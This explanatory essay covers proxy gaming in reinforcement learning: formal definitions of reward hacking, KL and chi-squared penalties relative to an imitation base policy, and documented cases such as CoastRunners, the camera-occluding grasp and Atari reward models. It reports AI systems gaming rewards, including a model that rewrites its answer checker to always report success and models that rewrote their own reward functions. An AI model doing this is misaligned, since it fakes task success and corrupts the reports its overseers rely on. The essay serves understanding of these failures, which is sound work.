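# Proxy gaming in reinforcement learning, and whether observed behaviour can guard against strategies nobody has used

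## Background: proxy rewards and records of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer program, the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots. The reward seldom measures exactly what the designers care about. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This would be proxy gaming, in which an agent scores highly on a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal but does badly at the goal itself. Most papers call it reward hacking, and some call it specification gaming.

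One possible remedy for proxy gaming is to learn from observed behaviour. Human drivers mostly keep to limits that nobody has managed to write into a formula, and an agent that learned from a record of their driving might learn those limits too. But an agent in training also tries things that no driver ever did. Whether the record can guard against those actions depends on what a record contains, and a few basic concepts of reinforcement learning make that question precise.

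### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a good policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, so an action that earns no reward now can still be the right one if it leads to enough reward later.

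Most formal treatments count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step, in which case 0.99 describes an agent that expects to go on for about a hundred steps. The expected discounted sum is the policy's return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it for a policy π and a reward function R as

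J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the situation and action at each step and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales: with it, an agent that earns 5 at every step has a return of 5.

The return can also be written in terms of a policy's occupancy measure, and much of the theory of proxy gaming uses this form. The occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is how often the policy visits situation s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a relative frequency, and its values over all situations and actions add up to 1. For example, if a cleaning robot spends its first step in the hallway and every later step in the kitchen, and γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 0.1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the kitchen.

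Now group the terms of the return by situation and action instead of by time. Each visit to the pair (s, a) at step t contributes (1 − γ)γ^t times R(s, a), and the expected total of those weights for one pair is exactly μ(s, a). So

J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs. If the robot earns 0 in the hallway and 2 in the kitchen, its return is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and adding up the discounted rewards step by step gives the same figure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the same identity, without the rescaling, as the starting point for their formal definition of the problem.

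Suppose two reward functions agree on every situation and action that a policy ever reaches, but differ greatly elsewhere. The identity multiplies each difference by μ, which is zero wherever the policy never goes, so the policy has the same return under both functions. Watching the policy, even forever and with the reward recorded for each action, therefore cannot show which function is the right one. A different policy that reaches those other situations and actions may have a very high return under one function and a very low return under the other.

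### Why designers settle for a proxy

The true reward is what the designers want, though they usually can't write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and nobody knows which function corresponds to a well-scrambled egg. A designer can write a simple function that roughly captures the task, but the robot may then score well on it without doing what the designer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the designers of a self-driving car also have to weigh arrival time, comfort and compliance with traffic law against one another, and several of these are hard to measure.

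Designers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer usually has some range of behaviour in mind and picks a reward that captures the goal within that range. One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars move among many human drivers. The true reward is short commuting time for everybody, and average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. The same argument applies to a proxy that a computer learns from human judgements instead of taking from a hand-written formula. Such a proxy fits the examples that people judged and, if the learning went well, other examples of the same sort.

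In both cases, the evidence for the proxy comes from a limited range of behaviour. By the identity above, this evidence gives no information about the reward of behaviour outside it. Training searches for high proxy reward both inside and outside that range.

### Learning from a record

In what follows, a record is the observed behaviour of a population of people or earlier computer systems. Engineers can use records in several ways.

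The most direct way to use a record of expert behaviour is to copy it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that behaviour cloning does this by fitting a policy that predicts the expert's action from the situation, using the recorded pairs of situations and actions as examples. The method needs no reward, but it assumes that the expert acted well, and its training objective measures error only on the situations in the record.

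Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind observed behaviour. Given an experienced driver's routes across a city, a cloned policy learns to turn right at a certain junction, whereas inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the whole route. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, since it makes all routes equally good.

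Some tasks are hard for people to demonstrate and easy for them to judge. Nobody can show a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body how to do a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looked more like one. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and trained a network (a reward model) to predict which clip they would prefer. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

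e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

so that a lead of one point means a preference about 73% of the time. The agent then trains on the model's predictions as its proxy reward. Here the record consists of judgements of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and the agent's own attempts supply the clips.

A designer can also train the agent to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with the distance between its policy and a base policy. The base policy usually imitates the recorded behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the standard practice at that time for leading language models, whose base policy is a network trained to predict text.

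### Two measures of distance from a base policy

A penalty of this kind needs a measure of distance, and two are in common use. Write π(a) for the probability of action a under the new policy and β(a) for its probability under the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

and the chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ( π(a) / β(a) − 1 )

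KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both start from the likelihood ratio π(a)/β(a), which is 10 if the new policy π takes action a ten times as often as the base policy β does. Both average over the actions the new policy takes. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio, measured in nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence that an observer watching the new policy should expect to collect that it is the new policy acting and not the base policy. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one.

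KL and chi-squared divergence are both zero when the policies are identical, and both infinite if the new policy ever takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability. Between these extremes they differ greatly. An action that has become 10 times as likely enters the KL average as 2.3 and the chi-squared average as 9, and one that has become 1,000 times as likely enters as 6.9 and 999. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared because its terms grow exponentially with the log-ratio, while KL's grow linearly, so chi-squared puts a much larger penalty on actions that the base policy almost never takes.

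Neither measure is symmetric, so the distance from π to β can differ from the distance from β to π. In a task with many steps, one can compare the two policies' action probabilities in each situation or their occupancy measures, and the results can be very different. For a single decision, the two comparisons are equivalent.

### Three strategies, one of them unseen

In an invented example, people face one situation and make one decision, choosing among three strategies, A, B and C. This is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem, called a bandit. Because there are no later steps, discounting has no effect, and a policy's occupancy measure is how often it picks each strategy. Observers have watched a population make this choice many times. People used A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time, and never used C.

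| Strategy | Share in the record | Imitator's probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.399 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 10 | −10 |

The designers can see the proxy reward of every strategy, but the true reward only of what people have done. The proxy matches the true reward on every choice in the record, so no test against the record could reveal a flaw in it. The population's average is 5.4 by either measure. An agent that maximises the proxy picks C every time, a choice absent from the record, and gets a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10.

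In the imitator's column, C has a probability of one in a thousand, even though nobody in the population uses it, because the imitator has only a finite record to learn from. If a population did use C once in a thousand choices, a record of a thousand choices would still contain no C about 37% of the time, so the record does not justify a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that an imitator in an unfamiliar setting has to assign meaningful probability to many actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it has too little information to rule them out.

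By itself, this caution is nearly harmless. An agent that acted as the imitator predicts would earn an average true reward of 5.384, compared with the population's 5.4. The KL divergence from the population to the imitator is about 0.001 nats, so the imitator is also an excellent model by the usual standard.

The problem arises when the imitator becomes the base policy for an agent that maximises the proxy. A policy that always uses C is infinitely far from the population's real behaviour by both KL and chi-squared, but its distance from the imitator is 6.9 nats by KL and 999 by chi-squared. (For a policy that always uses B, the distances from the imitator are 0.92 nats and 1.5.) A penalty based on distance from the imitator therefore doesn't rule out C, and whether the agent uses C depends on how heavily the designers weight the penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy and a trusted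 population can both lie within any small KL distance of the imitator while the KL divergence from the policy to the population is infinite. The imitator itself is an example, because it is at distance zero from itself but sometimes uses C, which the population never does.

The absence of C from the record doesn't show that the imitator should have put C at zero. People may have known what C would do, or they may never have thought of it, and the record is the same either way. They also don't always choose well, since they use A more often than B although B is worth more. If the true reward of C were +10 instead of −10, the record could be the same, but an agent that refused C would miss the best strategy available. C scores highest on the proxy in both cases, but it is the right choice in only one. What in the record, if anything, could an agent use to learn to avoid C?

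## What counts as proxy gaming

In the three-strategy example, an agent that always picked C would earn 10 by the proxy and −10 by the true reward, and almost anyone would call that proxy gaming. Other true values of C are harder to classify. If C were worth 5.5, the agent would do slightly better than the population's average of 5.4, but worse than if it always picked B. If C were worth 9.9, the proxy would overrate it by one per cent and the agent would still be right to pick it. Whether either case counts as proxy gaming depends on which of the definitions proposed by researchers is used.

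### Names for the failure

The usual terms don't settle what counts as proxy gaming. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) credits Krakovna and colleagues with defining specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It traces "reward hacking" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on agents that exploit flaws in a reward function. Most authors use the two terms interchangeably. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses specification gaming both as another name for reward hacking and as one of six kinds of it.

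*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward is given for the wrong thing from cases where the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets the agent skip the challenge. The designer would have to change the reward in the first case and fix the environment in the second. But the boundary is fuzzy, as the same work acknowledges, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

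In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the source of the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the computer memory that stores the score. *RH-Detect* (2026), a test dataset for detecting such behaviour, includes a programming example in which a model has to solve a number puzzle and can edit the file that checks its answer. The model replaces the checking function with one that always reports success. *RH-Detect* distinguishes this from evaluation gaming, in which the model passes an automated check without a genuine solution. For instance, a model that has to sort documents into groups might just write down the group numbers that the check expects.

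Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and call the sharp distinction others had drawn between the two somewhat imprecise. If the description of each situation includes the state of the sensors and the memory, a reward function could in principle penalise any interference with them, so an agent that tampers is exploiting a reward function that failed to do so. Tampering has also been observed in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models were trained on tasks that were progressively easier to game, then rewrote their own reward function in under 1% of cases without being trained to do so.

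People disagree more actively about whether reward hacking requires a training reward at all. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, argues that people use the term for two different things. One is misspecified-reward exploitation, in which training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the training reward but that the developers did not want. Diagnosing it requires knowing what the model trained on. The other is task gaming, in which a model cheats on a task it has just been given in words. For example, a user asks for a haiku about nature and mentions that the score will depend on the syllables and the number of nature words, and the model writes "tree" five times as its first line. Anyone can see that this is cheating without knowing how the model learned to do it.

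Exploiting a training reward and gaming a user's task often occur together, but either can occur alone. A language model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter the raters, which exploits its training reward without cheating on any task a user set. The essay also cites evidence that models can learn task gaming from training on documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward to reinforce it. Better training rewards would not fix a habit learned this way, which is one of the essay's reasons for distinguishing the two. It suggests reserving "reward hacking" for the training sense, which fits the definitions in the literature more closely. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar choice and calls the other kind "deployment-time specification gaming".

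In the strict sense, proxy gaming requires a proxy that the agent was trying to maximise in training. The argument for the wider sense is that a task's scoring rule is also a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants, and any such rule can be tested for whether it ranks behaviour in the right order. The best-known formal definition formalises this test without mentioning training.

### Two rewards that disagree about a pair of policies

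Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

so that a switch from π to π′ raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. If the set contains no such pair, the two functions are unhackable. An agent that improves its proxy return can then never reduce its true return, though it may leave it unchanged. Skalse and colleagues leave the training process out on purpose. Reinforcement learning often stops at policies that are far from optimal and sometimes jumps to very different ones, so they ask whether any improvement by the proxy could be a deterioration in truth.

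Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and each clean room earns a fixed reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every room. If the designer forgets the kitchen and sets the rewards to 1, 1 and 0, the proxy is unhackable. A set of rooms that scores higher than another on this proxy includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The other set can at most make up the difference with the kitchen, so its true reward is never higher. If the designer also forgets the bedroom, the proxy becomes hackable. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2.

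A designer might also include all the rooms in the proxy but ignore differences in their value. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3). Roughly, a designer can leave out details if together they matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

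In this example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Once it can act at random, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, on 90% of days, has a higher proxy return than one that cleans only the kitchen every day (0.9 against 0), but a lower true return (0.9 against 1). When both robots cleaned every day, their true returns were equal, so the attic robot's higher proxy return didn't contradict the true reward.

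### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions, because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. If a change of policy changes the occupancy measure by d(s, a), the return under a reward function R changes by

Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation, it can be adjusted slightly in any direction, because every probability has room to rise or fall. The adjustments that leave the return under R₁ unchanged form a plane, with adjustments that raise the return on one side and adjustments that lower it on the other. The same is true for R₂. If the two planes differ, they cross, and some adjustments improve R₁ while harming R₂. Even a very small adjustment of this kind produces a policy that forms a hackable pair with the original.

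To avoid this, the planes must coincide, with improvements on the same side. Because returns are linear, the planes keep their direction across the whole space of policies, so R₁ and R₂ then rank all policies identically. The only exception is when one reward function gives every policy the same return, because it then ranks no policy above another. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning they rank policies identically, or if one of them is constant. The argument needs only a small neighbourhood of policies, so it also covers the set of all policies that come close to the best possible proxy return, as a well-trained agent's would, and the set of all policies that are nearly free of randomness.

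Even a small error in the proxy can make it hackable. Let the proxy rewards of A, B and C be 5, 6 and 10 as before, and let C's true reward be 9.9, so that both functions rank the three strategies in the same order. A policy that picks C with probability 0.202 and A otherwise has a higher proxy return than always picking B (6.01 against 6), but a lower true return (about 5.99 against 6). The pair is therefore hackable, although the loss is only about a hundredth of a point and an agent that maximised the proxy would always pick C, which is also the best choice under the true reward.

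The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its own negative, which eventually reverses every ranking. With finitely many policies, there is a first point at which two policies that the true reward ranks differently become equal. No pair has reversed by then, so the reward function at that point loses a distinction but never contradicts the true reward. With a full neighbourhood of policies there is no such point, because some pair reverses as soon as the ranking starts to change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so it cannot treat some policies as equal while still ranking others differently.

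Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". Their main worry is that it is symmetric. It counts a complicated behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as well as the reverse, but an agent that trains on the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change in the process, so it does little harm that the dishwashing reward would give it no credit for doing so. They also point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small disagreements, or weight each disagreement by how likely it is to come up in training.

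*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the idea of ignoring small disagreements to a related problem. Some agents plan or train inside a world model, a learned simulation of their environment, and may find behaviour that works in the simulation but not in reality. The paper calls a world model exploitable if some policy does better than another in the simulation but worse in reality. It shows that the impossibility result carries over to this setting. Given a neighbourhood of policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks policies exactly as reality does, or all policies do equally well in the simulation or in reality. The paper then adds a tolerance ε, so that a disagreement counts only if one policy beats the other by more than ε in the simulation and does worse by more than ε in reality. For rewards between 0 and 1, it proves how far ahead an agent can plan before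 such disagreements become possible.

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted sum of rewards is 100. If the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most 0.0001, the paper's formula rules out disagreements of more than about 1. If they are off by up to 0.01, it rules out only disagreements of more than about 50, which is half the largest possible sum.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking in terms of single actions instead of whole policies. It occurs when the proxy reward is far above the true reward for some action in some situation. C fits this definition. But if a designer took a perfect proxy and added 1,000 to the reward of every action, the new proxy would satisfy the definition everywhere, even though the best policy would be the same. The definition also applies to situations that no policy can reach. It can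 help locate errors in a proxy, but it can't be used to tell whether they affect what an agent does.

### When leaving something out must do harm

If a pair is hackable, a change that improves the proxy score could do harm, but it won't necessarily. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising the proxy for long enough is certain to do harm. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but resources are limited. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. A robot gradually changes the world, within those limits, to push the proxy as high as it will go.

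If this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Such an outcome need not be terrible, since the minimum might be tolerable. But the main theorem shows that, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, the robot will eventually push the world's value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the possible states worth at least u must form a closed and bounded set.) Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this in simple cases. If the value that one more unit of resources adds to an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows,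 a huge amount of one attribute can't make up for a huge loss of another. Second, some attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Resources are limited so that the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If we invent a starting point with 4 each of revenue and engagement and 5.8 each of diversity and well-being, the total is 19.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four amounts equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the early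 stages, when the total was rising too, would conclude that it was a good proxy.

The loss in the example is modest because the limit on squares also stops any attribute from falling very far below zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require an omitted attribute that can fall much further. The other important assumption is that the attributes compete for resources. Leaving out the kitchen was harmless in the cleaning robot example (at least while the robot did not act at random) because cleaning the attic didn't make the kitchen any dirtier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the damage disappears if the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current level, since any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. They call this hard because the designers would have to protect many things they have not listed.

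### A definition that starts from a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues object that Skalse's definition rules out almost every usable proxy. They want a definition to separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that were bad from the start, because an agent that maximises the negative of the true reward does badly, but this is hardly hacking. They also want it to set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred, since a mediocre result is not necessarily a hack.

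They use a base policy for both purposes. Let R be the true reward, R̃ the proxy and β the base policy. R̃ counts as a proxy if its correlation with R is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. The correlation is

r = E[ (R̃ − J(β, R̃)) / σ̃ · (R − J(β, R)) / σ ]

where E averages over the base policy's occupancy measure, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Average speed in the traffic simulator passes this test. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that someone has optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of a policy that maximises it.

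Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to Skalse's than it looks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse's definition to just two policies, one that maximises the proxy and one that serves as a reference. The pair of rewards is then hackable only if the proxy-maximising policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the reference policy. Apart from ties, this is the same threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues use. In effect, they reduce the infinitely many comparisons in Skalse's definition to the one that designers care about most, and add a test of whether the proxy was reasonable to begin with.

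Whether behaviour counts as hacking depends heavily on the base policy. In the three-strategy example, if the base policy is the population's real behaviour, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of exactly 1, because they agree about A and B and nobody uses C. If the base policy is the imitator, C has a probability of one in a thousand and the correlation drops to about 0.48. If C were worth −100 instead of −10, the correlation would be about −0.14. The reward function would then fail the test for a proxy, and under the definition an agent that always picked C would not be hacking. So if the base policy occasionally uses an exploit, the definition can miss the case because the exploit is too harmful.

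*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) criticises both definitions. Hackability in Skalse's sense doesn't establish whether the trained policy is harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition allows any choice of base policy, so an agent that does worse than the base policy may only have missed a very high standard. Comparing an agent with a single reference point also doesn't distinguish a small loss from a disaster.

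Their alternative has two reference points. The baseline value is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. They formalise this as a course of events that is independent of the true reward and that the shortest possible program could generate. They illustrate the two values with the building game Minecraft, where the baseline is a city that players have built and keep improving, and a typical orthogonal outcome is a random arrangement of blocks. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up just below the baseline, while an agent that turns the city into arbitrary rubble has destroyed nearly everything of value.

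This supplies the missing scale. However, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, the argument that very short programs produce worthless worlds is informal and depends on the programming language. The scale measures how bad an outcome is, whatever caused it, so it can be used to grade cases of proxy gaming but not to identify them. A badly built robot could produce a very bad outcome without maximising any proxy, and an agent could game a proxy and do little damage.

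### The record as part of the definition

Skalse's and Laidlaw's definitions are easiest to tell apart when only C's true reward varies. In every row below, the proxy gives C a reward of 10 and the base policy is the population's real behaviour, which never includes C.

| True reward of C | Skalse and colleagues, over all stochastic policies | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | Hackable | Hackable |
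| 5.5 | Hackable | Not hackable |
| 9.9 | Hackable | Not hackable |
| 10 | Unhackable | Not hackable |

Skalse's definition covers every error in the ranking, so it puts a proxy that is one per cent off in the same class as a disastrous one. Laidlaw's definition covers the disastrous proxy but excludes the case where C is worth 5.5. In that case the proxy leads the agent away from B and the agent loses half a point, but the definition doesn't count this as gaming because the agent still does better than the population.

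Laidlaw and colleagues' definition allows the proxy to differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. They consider this an advantage because they argue that real proxies differ in this way, and they designed the definition to fit them. If the base policy is the observed population, whether a reward function counts as a proxy depends only on how well it correlates with the true reward over the recorded behaviour. If that correlation is below 1, an agent can lose true reward just by doing familiar things too often. Here the correlation is 1, so any gain on the proxy from using A and B in new proportions is also a gain in true reward, and the agent can do worse than the population only by doing something the population never did.

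The record and the correlation are the same in all four rows of the table. Under Laidlaw's definition, whether C counts as proxy gaming depends on whether its true reward is above or below 5.4, the population's average. The designers can get that average from the record, but not which side of it C is on.

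## Documented cases in games, simulators and robots

In most documented cases, the designers learned how highly their own version of C scored when they watched an agent do it. The earliest cases come from outside reinforcement learning, but in each one a program searched for high scores and a person took the score as a sign of something else.

### Two early cases

Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb, called heuristics, including heuristics for finding other heuristics. Every concept had a number called its Worth, which could be as high as 1,000. When Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, the Worth of one weapon fell from 500 to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*. Each concept also had a slot for its creator's name. At first every slot held Lenat's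 name, but more and more came to hold the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

Each heuristic in Lenat's program Eurisko had a Worth value, which was a proxy for its usefulness. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an encyclopedia entry on an AI safety forum, describe a heuristic that inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics. This raised its Worth almost to the maximum and made Eurisko use it more often. The closest thing to a record of observed behaviour in this case is the set of heuristics that Lenat wrote by hand, which did not include this one because Eurisko had generated it. Lenat left the program running overnight and removed errors in the morning.

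The second case is an electronic circuit described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidate designs and copies the best ones with random changes. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly alternating signal. According to Skalse and colleagues, the circuit instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers rather than generating its own. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) adds that a long track on the circuit board served as the antenna, which the experimenters established only after exhaustive testing.

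Engineers have built radio receivers for over a century, but using one in place of an oscillator was a new strategy for this task. The strategy also depended on features of the laboratory that no one had thought of as part of the experiment. According to an abstract reproduced in FoAM's *Adaptive machines*, only unconstrained physical systems in real environments can construct new sensors of this kind. A simulated circuit would have had no stray radio waves to pick up unless somebody had programmed them in.

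### The boat and the hand

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a test of learning algorithms on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The proxy was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route rather than by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

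DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward is positive when some measure of progress increases and negative by the same amount when it decreases. Discounting aside, an agent that returns to its starting point then gets no net reward, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap.

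OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course and an agent that imitated them would do the same. This assumes that the loop is absent or very rare in ordinary play. That is a reasonable guess about people who want to win a race, but OpenAI did not report searching human play for the loop.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object, using a reward model fitted to human evaluators' preferences. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators watched this on video and approved of it because they could not judge depth. The developers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

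Nobody demonstrating a grasp would have done this, so recordings of human grasping would not have included it. But the reward model learned from clips of the robot's own attempts, including false grasps that the evaluators had mistaken for real ones. More judgements from the same camera view would have reinforced the mistake.

### Learned rewards in Atari games

A learned reward can also fail when all the judgements behind it are correct. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents first imitated demonstrations by an expert game tester, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments the comparisons were made by a program, which chose the clip that had earned more points. The compared clips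 covered at most 340,000 of an agent's 50 million steps, or less than 1%.

While new comparisons kept arriving, the agents sometimes exploited the reward model, but not for long. Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than those trained with continuing feedback. The predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to badly timed rewards, which an agent can exploit. The models matched the score better over long stretches of play than over short ones. If a model rewarded standing near a key but not picking it up, an agent could get more reward by never picking it up.

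Ibarz and colleagues did not report whether the exploits occurred in the demonstrations or in the earlier agents' play. Their results suggest that the frozen models were trained on few examples of them. When feedback continued, any exploit that became common in the agent's play also appeared in the clips being compared, and the new judgements stopped it from being rewarded. Christiano and colleagues had also found that feedback during training stops an agent from exploiting weaknesses in a learned reward.

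When people made the comparisons, the reward models had other faults. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, though the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and collecting an easy hit after the restart. The demonstrations also had gaps. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, a strategy that can score heavily.

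### Nine flawed proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often flawed proxies lead to gaming, which anecdotes of this kind do not show. They used nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave one part of the goal the wrong weight, some substituted a different measure of the same idea, and one measured the goal in too small an area. For each proxy, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

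| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger agents | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Health costs weighted too low | No | No |
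| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Smooth movement weighted too low | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine settings, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who had tested only smaller agents and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted the drop.

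In the traffic setting where average speed replaces commuting time, cars on an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The learning agent controls a few of the cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

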